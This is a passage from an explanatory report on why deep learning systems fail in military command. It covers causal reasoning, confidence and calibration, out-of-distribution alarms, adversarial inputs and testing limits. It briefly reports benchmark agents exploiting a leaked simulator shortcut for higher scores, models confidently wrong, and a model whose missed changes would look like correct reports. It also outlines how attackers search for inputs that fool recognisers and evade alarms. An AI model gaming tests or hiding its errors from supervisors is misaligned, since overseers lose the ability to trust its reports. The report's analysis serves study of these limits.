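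The theorem also implies a limit on training. If the data fit two causal structures equally well, as the records of the 770 drones do, a larger network has no better basis for choosing between them than a smaller one. Richens and Everitt therefore stress that rewarding adaptation is not enough when the training data do not determine the causal model.

A system that adapts well across the whole set of shifts has learned more than correlations, whatever its architecture or training. A network's training method alone therefore can't establish that it is "merely correlative". Real systems cope with a much smaller set of shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect that these systems have learned some causal relations but not all. Their result assumes that decisions don't change the environment, which would exclude most of command, but *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli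 and Mohan extended it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do.

### New goals and new domains

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Here a world model is a list of probabilities for what happens next after each action in each situation. The agent must be able to achieve up to n sub-goals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent. A researcher offers it a series of either-or goals, and its choices reveal which alternative is more likely to succeed. If the true probability of an event is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

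√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that can manage 51 sub-goals with a 10% failure rate, the estimate is within about 11 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance, and within 0.67 points for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second margin still allows the agent to treat the rare event as impossible or as almost eight times as likely as it is. Richens and colleagues conclude that imperfect agents need not learn rare transitions, so a competent agent can have a good world model that leaves out the edge cases.

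Later work relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that choose partly at random or see only part of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires agents to perform well only on average, but finds that Pearl's counterfactual level still cannot be reached without further assumptions.

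Richens and colleagues also compared the two theorems and found that handling new domains requires strictly more knowledge than handling new goals. For example, an agent might work with a generator and the radar it powers. To plan for any goal, the agent only needs to know how often each combination of their on and off states follows each of its own actions. It cannot tell from those frequencies which machine depends on the other. It needs to know this causal direction to predict that the radar will go dark if a saboteur stops the generator, but that the generator will keep running if the saboteur switches off the radar.

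Much of the flexibility of current language models is the ability to handle new goals. A model that can write a supply plan, a computer program and an intelligence summary has shown that it can do a wide range of tasks, but this is weaker evidence that it would cope with a new theatre or an enemy who has changed tactics. Richens and colleagues also proved that where only the immediate result of an action matters, even perfect performance on every goal is no evidence of a world model.

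### The case that scale has changed the matter

The theorems themselves give a reason to expect progress. An agent that trains across many environments can keep its regret low in all of them only by learning how they work, so varied training rewards causal knowledge. The text that language models learn from is extremely varied, and it records more than passive observation because it includes reports of experiments and their results.

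There is also evidence that training on prediction alone can produce something like a causal model. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment in which a language model learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for board states outside the training data.

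Newer models also learn by acting. They run code, use tools and receive rewards when they succeed, and every action is an intervention whose result they can observe. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) tested how well 13 models could find the direct causes of an outcome in simulated systems, with a limited budget for observations and experiments. The variables had random names, so memorised facts were no help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in every system of one test set. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning can never get past association.

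Other models also do well, provided someone else poses the question. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about cause and effect in simulated systems from which the models could request data. When the question named the variables to compare, nine models scored 96% or more with at least one way of organising the agent's work.

*CausalGame* acknowledges that AI systems have also found mathematical proofs and algorithms that surpass decades of human effort. A proof's validity does not depend on how often similar steps appear in the training data, and a system cannot copy a new proof in full from an old one. These results are strong evidence against the view that large models only repeat familiar patterns. They are less informative about causal judgement in war, because a mathematician can state all the assumptions and software can check every step of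 a formal proof. Some facts are hidden from a commander, who also has few chances to find out whether an idea is right.

### Gaps in causal reasoning

Correct answers to causal questions don't prove that a model reasons causally, because it could be repeating the many causal statements in its training text. Sceptics call models that do this "causal parrots". An early benchmark, CLadder, posed about 10,000 problems across Pearl's three levels and supplied all the necessary information. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that even the best models of the time made systematic errors on interventions and counterfactuals. By early 2026, according to *What General Intelligence Requires*, the gap on interventions had narrowed for familiar kinds of problem, but performance still fell sharply when the variables had new names. GPT-6 Astra's results with random names suggest that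 this last finding is already out of date for the strongest models.

Models have more persistent difficulty deciding what to test. In systems with simple linear effects, Liu and colleagues found that 94.4% of the mistakes they could attribute arose before the model had made any comparison that would isolate a cause. In systems with more complicated effects, the figure was 84.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model, found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when it received results from properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 when the experiments left the other variables free to change.

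Giving one model a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but the model still ran almost no controlled experiments. Three other models did run them when given a written five-step procedure, and then succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. The test had no hidden variables, which made it easier in that respect than most real investigations.

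In a harder part of ACED, a production system such as a greenhouse or a data centre has begun to underperform for hidden reasons. The agent has about 25 controls and 15 experiments, and must recommend a fix and explain the problem. Each control's effect is assigned at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little. GPT-6 Astra got both the fix and the explanation right in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models when models were given the question, but it scored less than 4% on this part. When a system had two independent causes, no model found a working fix more than 6% of the time.

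Part of this shortfall arises because the test shows the agent only its latest result and its own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run. But finding a working fix is weak evidence of causal understanding. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them. This procedure found a working fix in 51% of the systems, and GPT-6 Astra found one in 53%.

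*CausalGame* is the closest of these tests to a military problem. Agents could deploy 200 trial drones before submitting a final design. The researchers tested 30 models, all older than GPT-6. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, brought back 68% of its drones on average, compared with 52% for random designs and 78% to 85% for the best possible ones. Removing the records' bias towards surviving drones raised the models' average from 63.8% to 72.5%, so that bias was a large part of the difficulty.

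In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 tried a weak antenna, which is close to the best choice, and 70% of its drones survived, but it returned to a stronger one for its final design. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its ordinary reasoning setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest. The simulator also accidentally revealed the names of some scenarios, and agents that noticed this shortcut scored 18.5 points higher on average. The researchers fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

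The evidence on counterfactuals is thinner. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62%. Common faults included missing causal steps and answers that reverted to real-world facts. The score is a rough guide at best, because another OpenAI model marked all the answers and such questions have no single correct answer.

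### Which version of the claim survives

Deep learning can produce systems that discover causes, so it is wrong to say that it can only learn correlations. But training does not guarantee that a system has learned the causal relations that matter in an unfamiliar situation, and a high score on familiar cases does not show that it has. The evidence for this is strongest for specialised networks that learn from recorded images and cannot experiment, such as the radar recognisers that identified vehicles by the ground around them, and weakest for the newest agents on problems where they can run their own trials.

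Military command offers few such problems, especially in a nuclear crisis. GPT-6 Astra found its causes by changing one variable at a time, and no one can study an adversary's reaction to a missile alert that way. Simulations allow as many trials as anyone wants, but an agent trained in one learns the causal rules its designers wrote, including their mistakes. An enemy can also deliberately break an association that a system depends on, for example by making launchers look like lorries. In these conditions, even a very capable model has to rely mainly on past records, which may fit several explanations that imply opposite actions. Human commanders have the same problem, because they have no experience of nuclear war either.

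## Why a system gives no warning at the edge of its knowledge

A system that relies on past records would be less dangerous if it flagged cases those records do not cover. The confidence figure that comes with each answer could serve as that flag, but it did not do so in the Air Force's 2021 target recogniser. Engineers have tried many ways to build a better warning, but each fails under conditions likely in war.

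### How scores become confidence

The formula that turns a classifier's scores into percentages is called softmax:

confidence in label k = e^(score of k) ÷ (e^(score of label 1) + e^(score of label 2) + … )

Suppose a recogniser has three labels, and a picture of a missile launcher scores 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tank". Softmax turns these scores into percentages by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all three. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the confidence in "launcher" is 148.4 ÷ 158.5, or 94%. A combine harvester matches none of the labels well and might score −5, −8 and −9. The gaps between the scores are the same, so the confidence in "launcher" is again 94%. Softmax only compares the labels with each other, and the three percentages have to add up to 100, which leaves no share for "none of these".

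The harvester could also have received three similar scores and a low confidence. Training did not determine whether its confidence would be high or low, because the training data contained no harvesters. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two, even though it looks like neither.

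In ReLU networks, a common type whose units set negative sums to zero, confidence can even rise with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores change linearly. An input that moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two scores grows roughly in proportion to the distance. With two labels, a gap of 0.5 gives a confidence of 62%. Ten times further out, the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%.

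The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. It also does not cover every classifier. Hein and his co-authors showed that a network whose units respond only to inputs near stored training examples gives almost equal percentages to all labels when an input is far from the data. They also trained ordinary image networks to give even percentages on random noise. This lowered the networks' confidence on several unrelated sets of images, with little effect on accuracy for the original task.

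### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a perfectly calibrated system reports 90% confidence, it is right 90% of the time. To measure miscalibration, engineers usually sort the answers into bands of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

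Poor calibration is often easy to repair. In temperature scaling, engineers divide all the scores by the same number before applying softmax. They choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Dividing by 2 would cut the launcher's 94% to 74%.

However, this match depends on the mix of cases in the held-out data. Suppose a recogniser reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 held-out images. In 800 of them the vehicle stands on open ground, and the recogniser gets 95% right, or 760. In the other 200 it stands in woodland, and the recogniser gets 70% right, or 140. The total is 900 correct out of 1,000, which matches the reported confidence exactly. If the unit then moves into a forest, the recogniser still reports 90% but is right only 70% of the time. Its weights have not changed, and engineers would need labelled images from the forest to correct the figure.

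### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers have therefore tried to build a separate alarm for inputs unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. They usually grade an alarm by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect alarm would give 100%.

The simplest warning rule flags an image when the model's top confidence falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues tested this and similar rules on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the rules also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The simplest rule also raises false alarms, because confidence falls when two known labels both fit. A familiar photograph of two objects can therefore score as low as an unfamiliar image, and the AUROC for telling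 such photographs from unfamiliar images was only about 60%.

Distance-based alarms use the network's second-to-last layer, which reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. The alarm goes off if an image's features are far from those of every known class. But a network may discard features that don't help separate the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. AUROC was only 53.7%, where 50% is chance, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. Larger networks keep more features and do better, but progress is slow. Even the largest one they tested, trained on internet-scale data, left an error of over 5% that no alarm based on its features could remove.

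The best alarm also depends on the subject matter. *SABRE*, a 2026 paper on choosing among detectors, reports that one confidence-type alarm scored 98.5% on natural photographs but 43.6% on images of human tissue. A score below 50% means that the alarm rated ordinary tissue as more suspicious than the real outliers. Distance-type alarms still worked on tissue. The SABRE system estimates how reliable each alarm is in the new field and ignores those that fail. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) also found that the best alarm changes from one field to another.

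An obvious shift is often easier to detect than a harmful one. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested alarms on AI models that work with code. One alarm scored 99.25% on models that write code when the programming language changed, although only as a check after the fact. On models that classify code, every alarm scored below 59% when the code's grammatical structure changed, even though that change substantially reduced the models' accuracy.

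Another option is to train several copies of a network and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This can work when several rules fit the data, as with the BERT copies that gave different answers on swapped sentences. But if the data clearly favour one wrong rule, all the copies learn it and agree. Collecting more data of the familiar kind can make the problem worse, because it narrows the range of rules that fit. Li and colleagues found that a related method, which keeps a spread of plausible weights instead of separate copies, became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

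Engineers can also add a label for "other" and supply examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then correctly labelled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. In a separate test, they trained a network to have low confidence on a wide range of outside images. This improved most of its alarms but cut its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A military buyer would face the same trade-off, because a recogniser that treats fog as unfamiliar will raise an alarm in fog, where the buyer would probably prefer it to keep working.

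### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right label. For a 90% guarantee with 99 spare examples, it works as follows:

1. Engineers take 99 labelled examples that played no part in training. For each, they calculate 1 minus the network's confidence in the right label, so that a bad miss gives a number near 1.
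2. They sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new input, the method returns every label for which 1 minus the confidence is no higher than the cut-off.

If the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So at least 90% of the time, it falls in the first 90 places and the set includes the right label. This holds however bad the network is, but a poor network has to return larger sets.

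The argument requires the 100 examples to be exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely. Ninety-nine peacetime images and one from a war are not exchangeable, because the wartime image always comes last. With a 95% guarantee, the toy missile-warning classifier would always return a single label, which would be right 99% of the time in peace and 50% in war. Even when the examples are exchangeable, the guarantee covers only the average over all inputs, so good results on open ground can hide bad ones in woodland.

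The versions statisticians have developed for changing data need either an estimate of how the data have changed or the correct answer after each prediction. A weather service gets such answers every day, but a nuclear warning system has no record of real attacks to learn from.

### What theory rules out

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether any method could reliably detect unfamiliar input in general. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They call detection learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest possible as it trains on more familiar data, whichever of the permitted kinds of unfamiliar input it then meets.

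They first proved that detection is not learnable if the familiar and unfamiliar data can be of any kind, because the two can then overlap. Suppose covered lorries are familiar and missile launchers under the same covers are not, so that some pictures could show either. The best alarm goes off for those pictures if disguised launchers are common and stays silent if they are rare. The training data contain no launchers and look the same in both situations, so the algorithm has to build the same alarm for both, and it will be wrong in at least one.

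Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the alarm comes from a family of rules with limited complexity, can flag any given input and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. For standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice because even a greyscale image of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 shades has more than 10^240 possible versions.

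Detection is learnable in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. But Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Their 2024 paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends the impossibility results to AUROC-style grading.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, then relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of data required need not be known in advance. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang's group. Detection does become learnable if unfamiliar inputs always lie at least a fixed distance from familiar ones. With enough data, every familiar input has a training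 example nearby, so the detector can flag any input that doesn't.

These theorems are about guarantees, and an alarm without one may still work well on most inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this is why practical alarms do better than the theory implies. Under their distance condition, the combine harvester may well be far enough from the training data to detect, but the launcher under a lorry's cover is unlikely to be, which makes it the more worrying case.

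### How well language models judge their own answers

A language model also uses softmax, but to choose the next fragment of text, so its percentages do not measure how likely a whole answer is to be true. Users usually ask the model how confident it is instead. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this reply is also generated text, based on how people express confidence rather than how often they are right.

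Some models nevertheless judge well how likely their answers are to be right. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been to a particular place could answer. They graded the replies with the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, had by far the worst score, at 0.367. The score rewards both accuracy and calibration, and a model can be better at one than the other.

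A model's confidence is much less reliable on problems at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to estimate its chances on each. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). It would have earned a better Brier score by reporting 50% every time.

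The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems. About 71% of the time, a problem that the model solved had a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The way the problems were selected probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a list of problems that a model predicts it can solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. Mathematicians are also poor judges of which open problems they can solve.

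On some tasks, a model's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong. This matters for military equipment that has to run a small model because it cannot rely on a connection to a data centre.

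Larger models can also fail without warning. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that leading models routinely reported 90% to 100% confidence but were right far less often. None declined to answer, although the scoring gave them no reason to. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, asked six models to judge authors' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would therefore be a poor way to catch these models' errors.

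### An irregular boundary

Missing warnings would matter less if people could predict which inputs a system will handle reliably. A human expert who succeeds at a hard task can usually be expected to succeed at easier ones, but this does not hold for language models.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper from November, measured this with easy questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote 136 seed prompts and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. They kept a seed only if at least three out of four people had solved it and at least one of five existing models had failed it at least once in four tries. At least one model also had to fail each variant. The failure rates therefore don't represent everyday use.

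The researchers then ran 18 models six times on every prompt. The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four on each prompt in a family. Each prompt's score is the share of all possible groups of four runs that contain no error. With one error in six runs, 5 of the 15 possible groups contain no error, so the prompt scores 33%. The family's score is the product of its four prompt scores, so a single error in 24 runs cuts it from 100% to 33%.

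The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. Some of this drop is expected from repetition alone. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated on certain prompts.

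Single human raters scored 90.8% on the seed prompts, so the best models were more accurate than a typical person on a single try. No one asked people to answer all four prompts four times, so the 85.8% has no human equivalent. People would make slips too. But the pattern of the models' errors is harder to anticipate, for several reasons:

- **Neighbouring questions tell little.** Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one prompt. The model answered the other three correctly all six times.
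- **Human difficulty is a poor guide.** People were most accurate on questions about images, where models were least accurate. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated.
- **Wrong answers often look normal.** In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so even the highest figure may not be a useful warning.

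About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text. Analysts of military imagery often have to judge positions and directions and count objects.

Some visual tasks have a much sharper boundary. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ActiveVision, a set of 85 images covering 17 tasks that require the viewer to keep looking back at the picture, such as tracing a tangled rope from end to end or counting patches that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per image. GPT-5.5, the best model, scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%, although it led most rankings for reasoning and coding at the time. Agents that could write and run their own image-analysis software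 scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, and often failed to notice when the software had gone wrong.

Errors on one kind of task would be especially hard for a supervisor to spot. In two tasks, the models had to name the differences between paired panels, much as an analyst compares satellite pictures from two dates. At its three highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.5 missed every difference and raised no false alarms. To a supervisor, its reports would have looked like correct reports that nothing had changed. The images are artificial, there are only five per task, and newer models may do much better. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score on the visual part of Humanity's First Exam was 90.2%, which suggests rapid progress on easier images at least.

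### Opponents who choose the inputs

Error rates, calibration and the conformal guarantee all describe inputs that arrive by chance, but an opponent can search for inputs that make the system fail. Even if only one disguise in 1,000 fools a recogniser, an opponent who can try 3,000 different disguises on a copy of it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then use it on every vehicle.

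An attacker with access to the network's weights can search much faster. They can hold the weights fixed and use the slope calculation from training to adjust the input instead, making many small changes that each raise the score of a wrong label. Such adversarial inputs can look almost unchanged to a person. They also defeat confidence thresholds, because more of the same changes can raise the network's confidence in the wrong answer. An attacker who knows about a separate alarm can also search for inputs that don't trigger it.

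Questions that defeat one model can also defeat others, and finding them does not require access to the weights. Humanity's First Exam gives a mild example. It searched for questions that defeated a handful of models, and newer models also made errors on them. Of the 18 models in the final results, 16 came out after data collection had ended. In one family of four prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, while the other three prompts caused few errors. An opponent could therefore practise on a public model and have some chance of fooling a secret one. Checking one company's model against another's would not reliably catch such errors.

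Engineers can respond with adversarial training, in which they generate inputs designed to fool the network and add them to the training data with the right labels. This makes the network harder to fool with the kinds of change they included, but an opponent can try others. Attackers in war are limited because they have to use paint, covers and decoys instead of editing pixels, and they rarely see the output of the enemy's system. But they also want their launchers to look as much like ordinary lorries as possible, and distance from the training data gives the least warning in that case.

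## Why testing cannot count or forecast the rarest failures

If a system does not flag its own errors, its builders can still try to measure beforehand how often it will make them, usually by running many test cases and counting the failures. This works well for common errors. But if an error occurs once in a million decisions, a test of ordinary size will probably not include it, and the builders have to decide how much confidence to place in a test with no failures.

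### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets, and engineers test it on n cases drawn independently from the same mix. It gets each case right with probability 1 − p, so the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 test cases and a 5% chance of passing all of 300.

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

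(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 100, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million such trials. These figures are upper bounds on the failure rate, not estimates of it, because a perfect system would produce the same record.

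A good system can also fail to meet the target in testing. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million, and the engineers would then need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to bring the bound back to one in a million.

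### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Reliability engineers studied these limits long before deep learning became common. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

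In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated how likely a program is to keep running after a failure-free test, assuming no prior opinion of its reliability. If the program has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 and only about a 1% chance of running for another 100,000. A 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a test lasting a billion hours.

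Fixing each error as it appears improves a program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most errors tend to show up first. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

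A claim stronger than testing can support needs other evidence, such as the developer's record. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. The remaining 8% chance is far too high for a system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence for ordinary software, but it only shows that the software meets a formal description of its task, and no one has a complete formal description of what a missile launcher looks like in a photograph.

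Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of one program, run on a million inputs, shared far more errors than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to cause another to fail. When a shared flaw disables several components at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Language models have the same weakness, and in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of 18 failed the same prompt.

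Showing that versions fail independently would take too long. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers who ran them for 100 years would most likely never see it happen.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the rule of three to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

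Testing for more common harms is manageable. Reported injuries occur about 70 times as often as deaths, so just under four million miles without a reported injury would be enough for the same comparison. A military buyer could check that a target recogniser makes fewer than one error in 1,000 images, provided the test images resemble those it will process in use. Driverless taxis also keep producing evidence in service because they drive in real traffic every day, whereas a system for nuclear command has no comparable way to build up a record.

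### Why command breaks the assumptions

For a command system, the number of trials is the smaller problem. Flight software is hard to test partly because it handles so many inputs per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take at different input rates if each trial took a tenth of a second. The answer was 1.14 million years for ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one a month. A system that advises on missile warnings would face few real decisions, and a simulator running one trial per second would complete three million in 35 days.

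Butler and Finelli add that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than running the program. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their own work, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit is then how far anyone can trust the simulator and the method of marking the answers. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since that depends on the system and the available evidence. Experts may disagree about the right command decision even afterwards, so marking three million answers would be very difficult.

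The test cases also have to represent real use. Let s be the share of real cases that belong to kinds missing from the test. The test says nothing about the failure rate on those, so the bound becomes roughly

s + 3 ÷ n

If s is 1%, three million trials without a failure support a bound of about 1%, and three billion would still support a bound of about 1%. No one knows s for a system that advises in a nuclear war, and it could be close to 100%.

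In a January 2025 debate, Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led a Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons, asked what data set anyone could use to train AI for nuclear war. "Thankfully, we don't have one," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. He was especially worried that a system would predict accurately in peacetime, leading people to trust it, and then go wrong in a crisis.

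This objection applies to some parts of the task more than others. Peacetime launches are useful for testing software that calculates a missile's flight path, because the same physics applies in an attack. They are much less useful for testing software that judges whether a strange set of signals is an attack, an exercise or a sensor fault, because an adversary's behaviour in a crisis may have no precedent.

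The trials in a simulated test may not be independent either. Suppose engineers write 3,000 scenarios and create 1,000 variations of each by changing the weather, time of day and unit positions, for a total of three million cases. If a system that handles one variation handles nearly all the others too, the test is equivalent to only about 3,000 independent trials, and a run with no failures gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate. Variations would be more informative for the language models in Humanity's First Exam, because those models often failed one of four closely related prompts and got the others right.

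The rule of three also bounds the failure rate only for randomly drawn cases, but an enemy can search for inputs that make the system fail. If a particular decoy fools a warning system every time, the failure rate during an attack using that decoy is 100%, even if such decoys made up less than a millionth of the test cases.

Finally, engineers keep changing the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of failure-free operation afterward can show that it didn't. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk, so a cautious buyer would have to start counting failure-free operation from zero with every new version.

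### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test with no failures can contain more information than the rule of three uses, because some right answers are closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these near misses to predict failures that had not yet occurred. They gave each prompt a risk score based on the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer, which they could measure even if the model refused every time in the test.

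For example, suppose engineers test 1,000 prompts. The highest probability of a harmful answer is 10^−4, and the tenth highest is 10^−6. As prompts become ten times rarer, from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of what it was. The method assumes that it keeps falling by the same proportion:

| Rarity of the prompt | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer |
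| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.19 | 6.5% |

With a million users, at least one prompt could therefore be expected to produce the harmful answer about 6.5% of the time, although no prompt in the test did so more than 0.01% of the time.

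Jones and colleagues turn this pattern into a straight line by using the score

score = −ln(−ln(p))

where p is the probability of the harmful answer. In the example, the score rises by 0.41 each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The actual method fits a line through the ten highest scores in the test, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, and extends it to the number of prompts expected in deployment. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but does not guarantee one.

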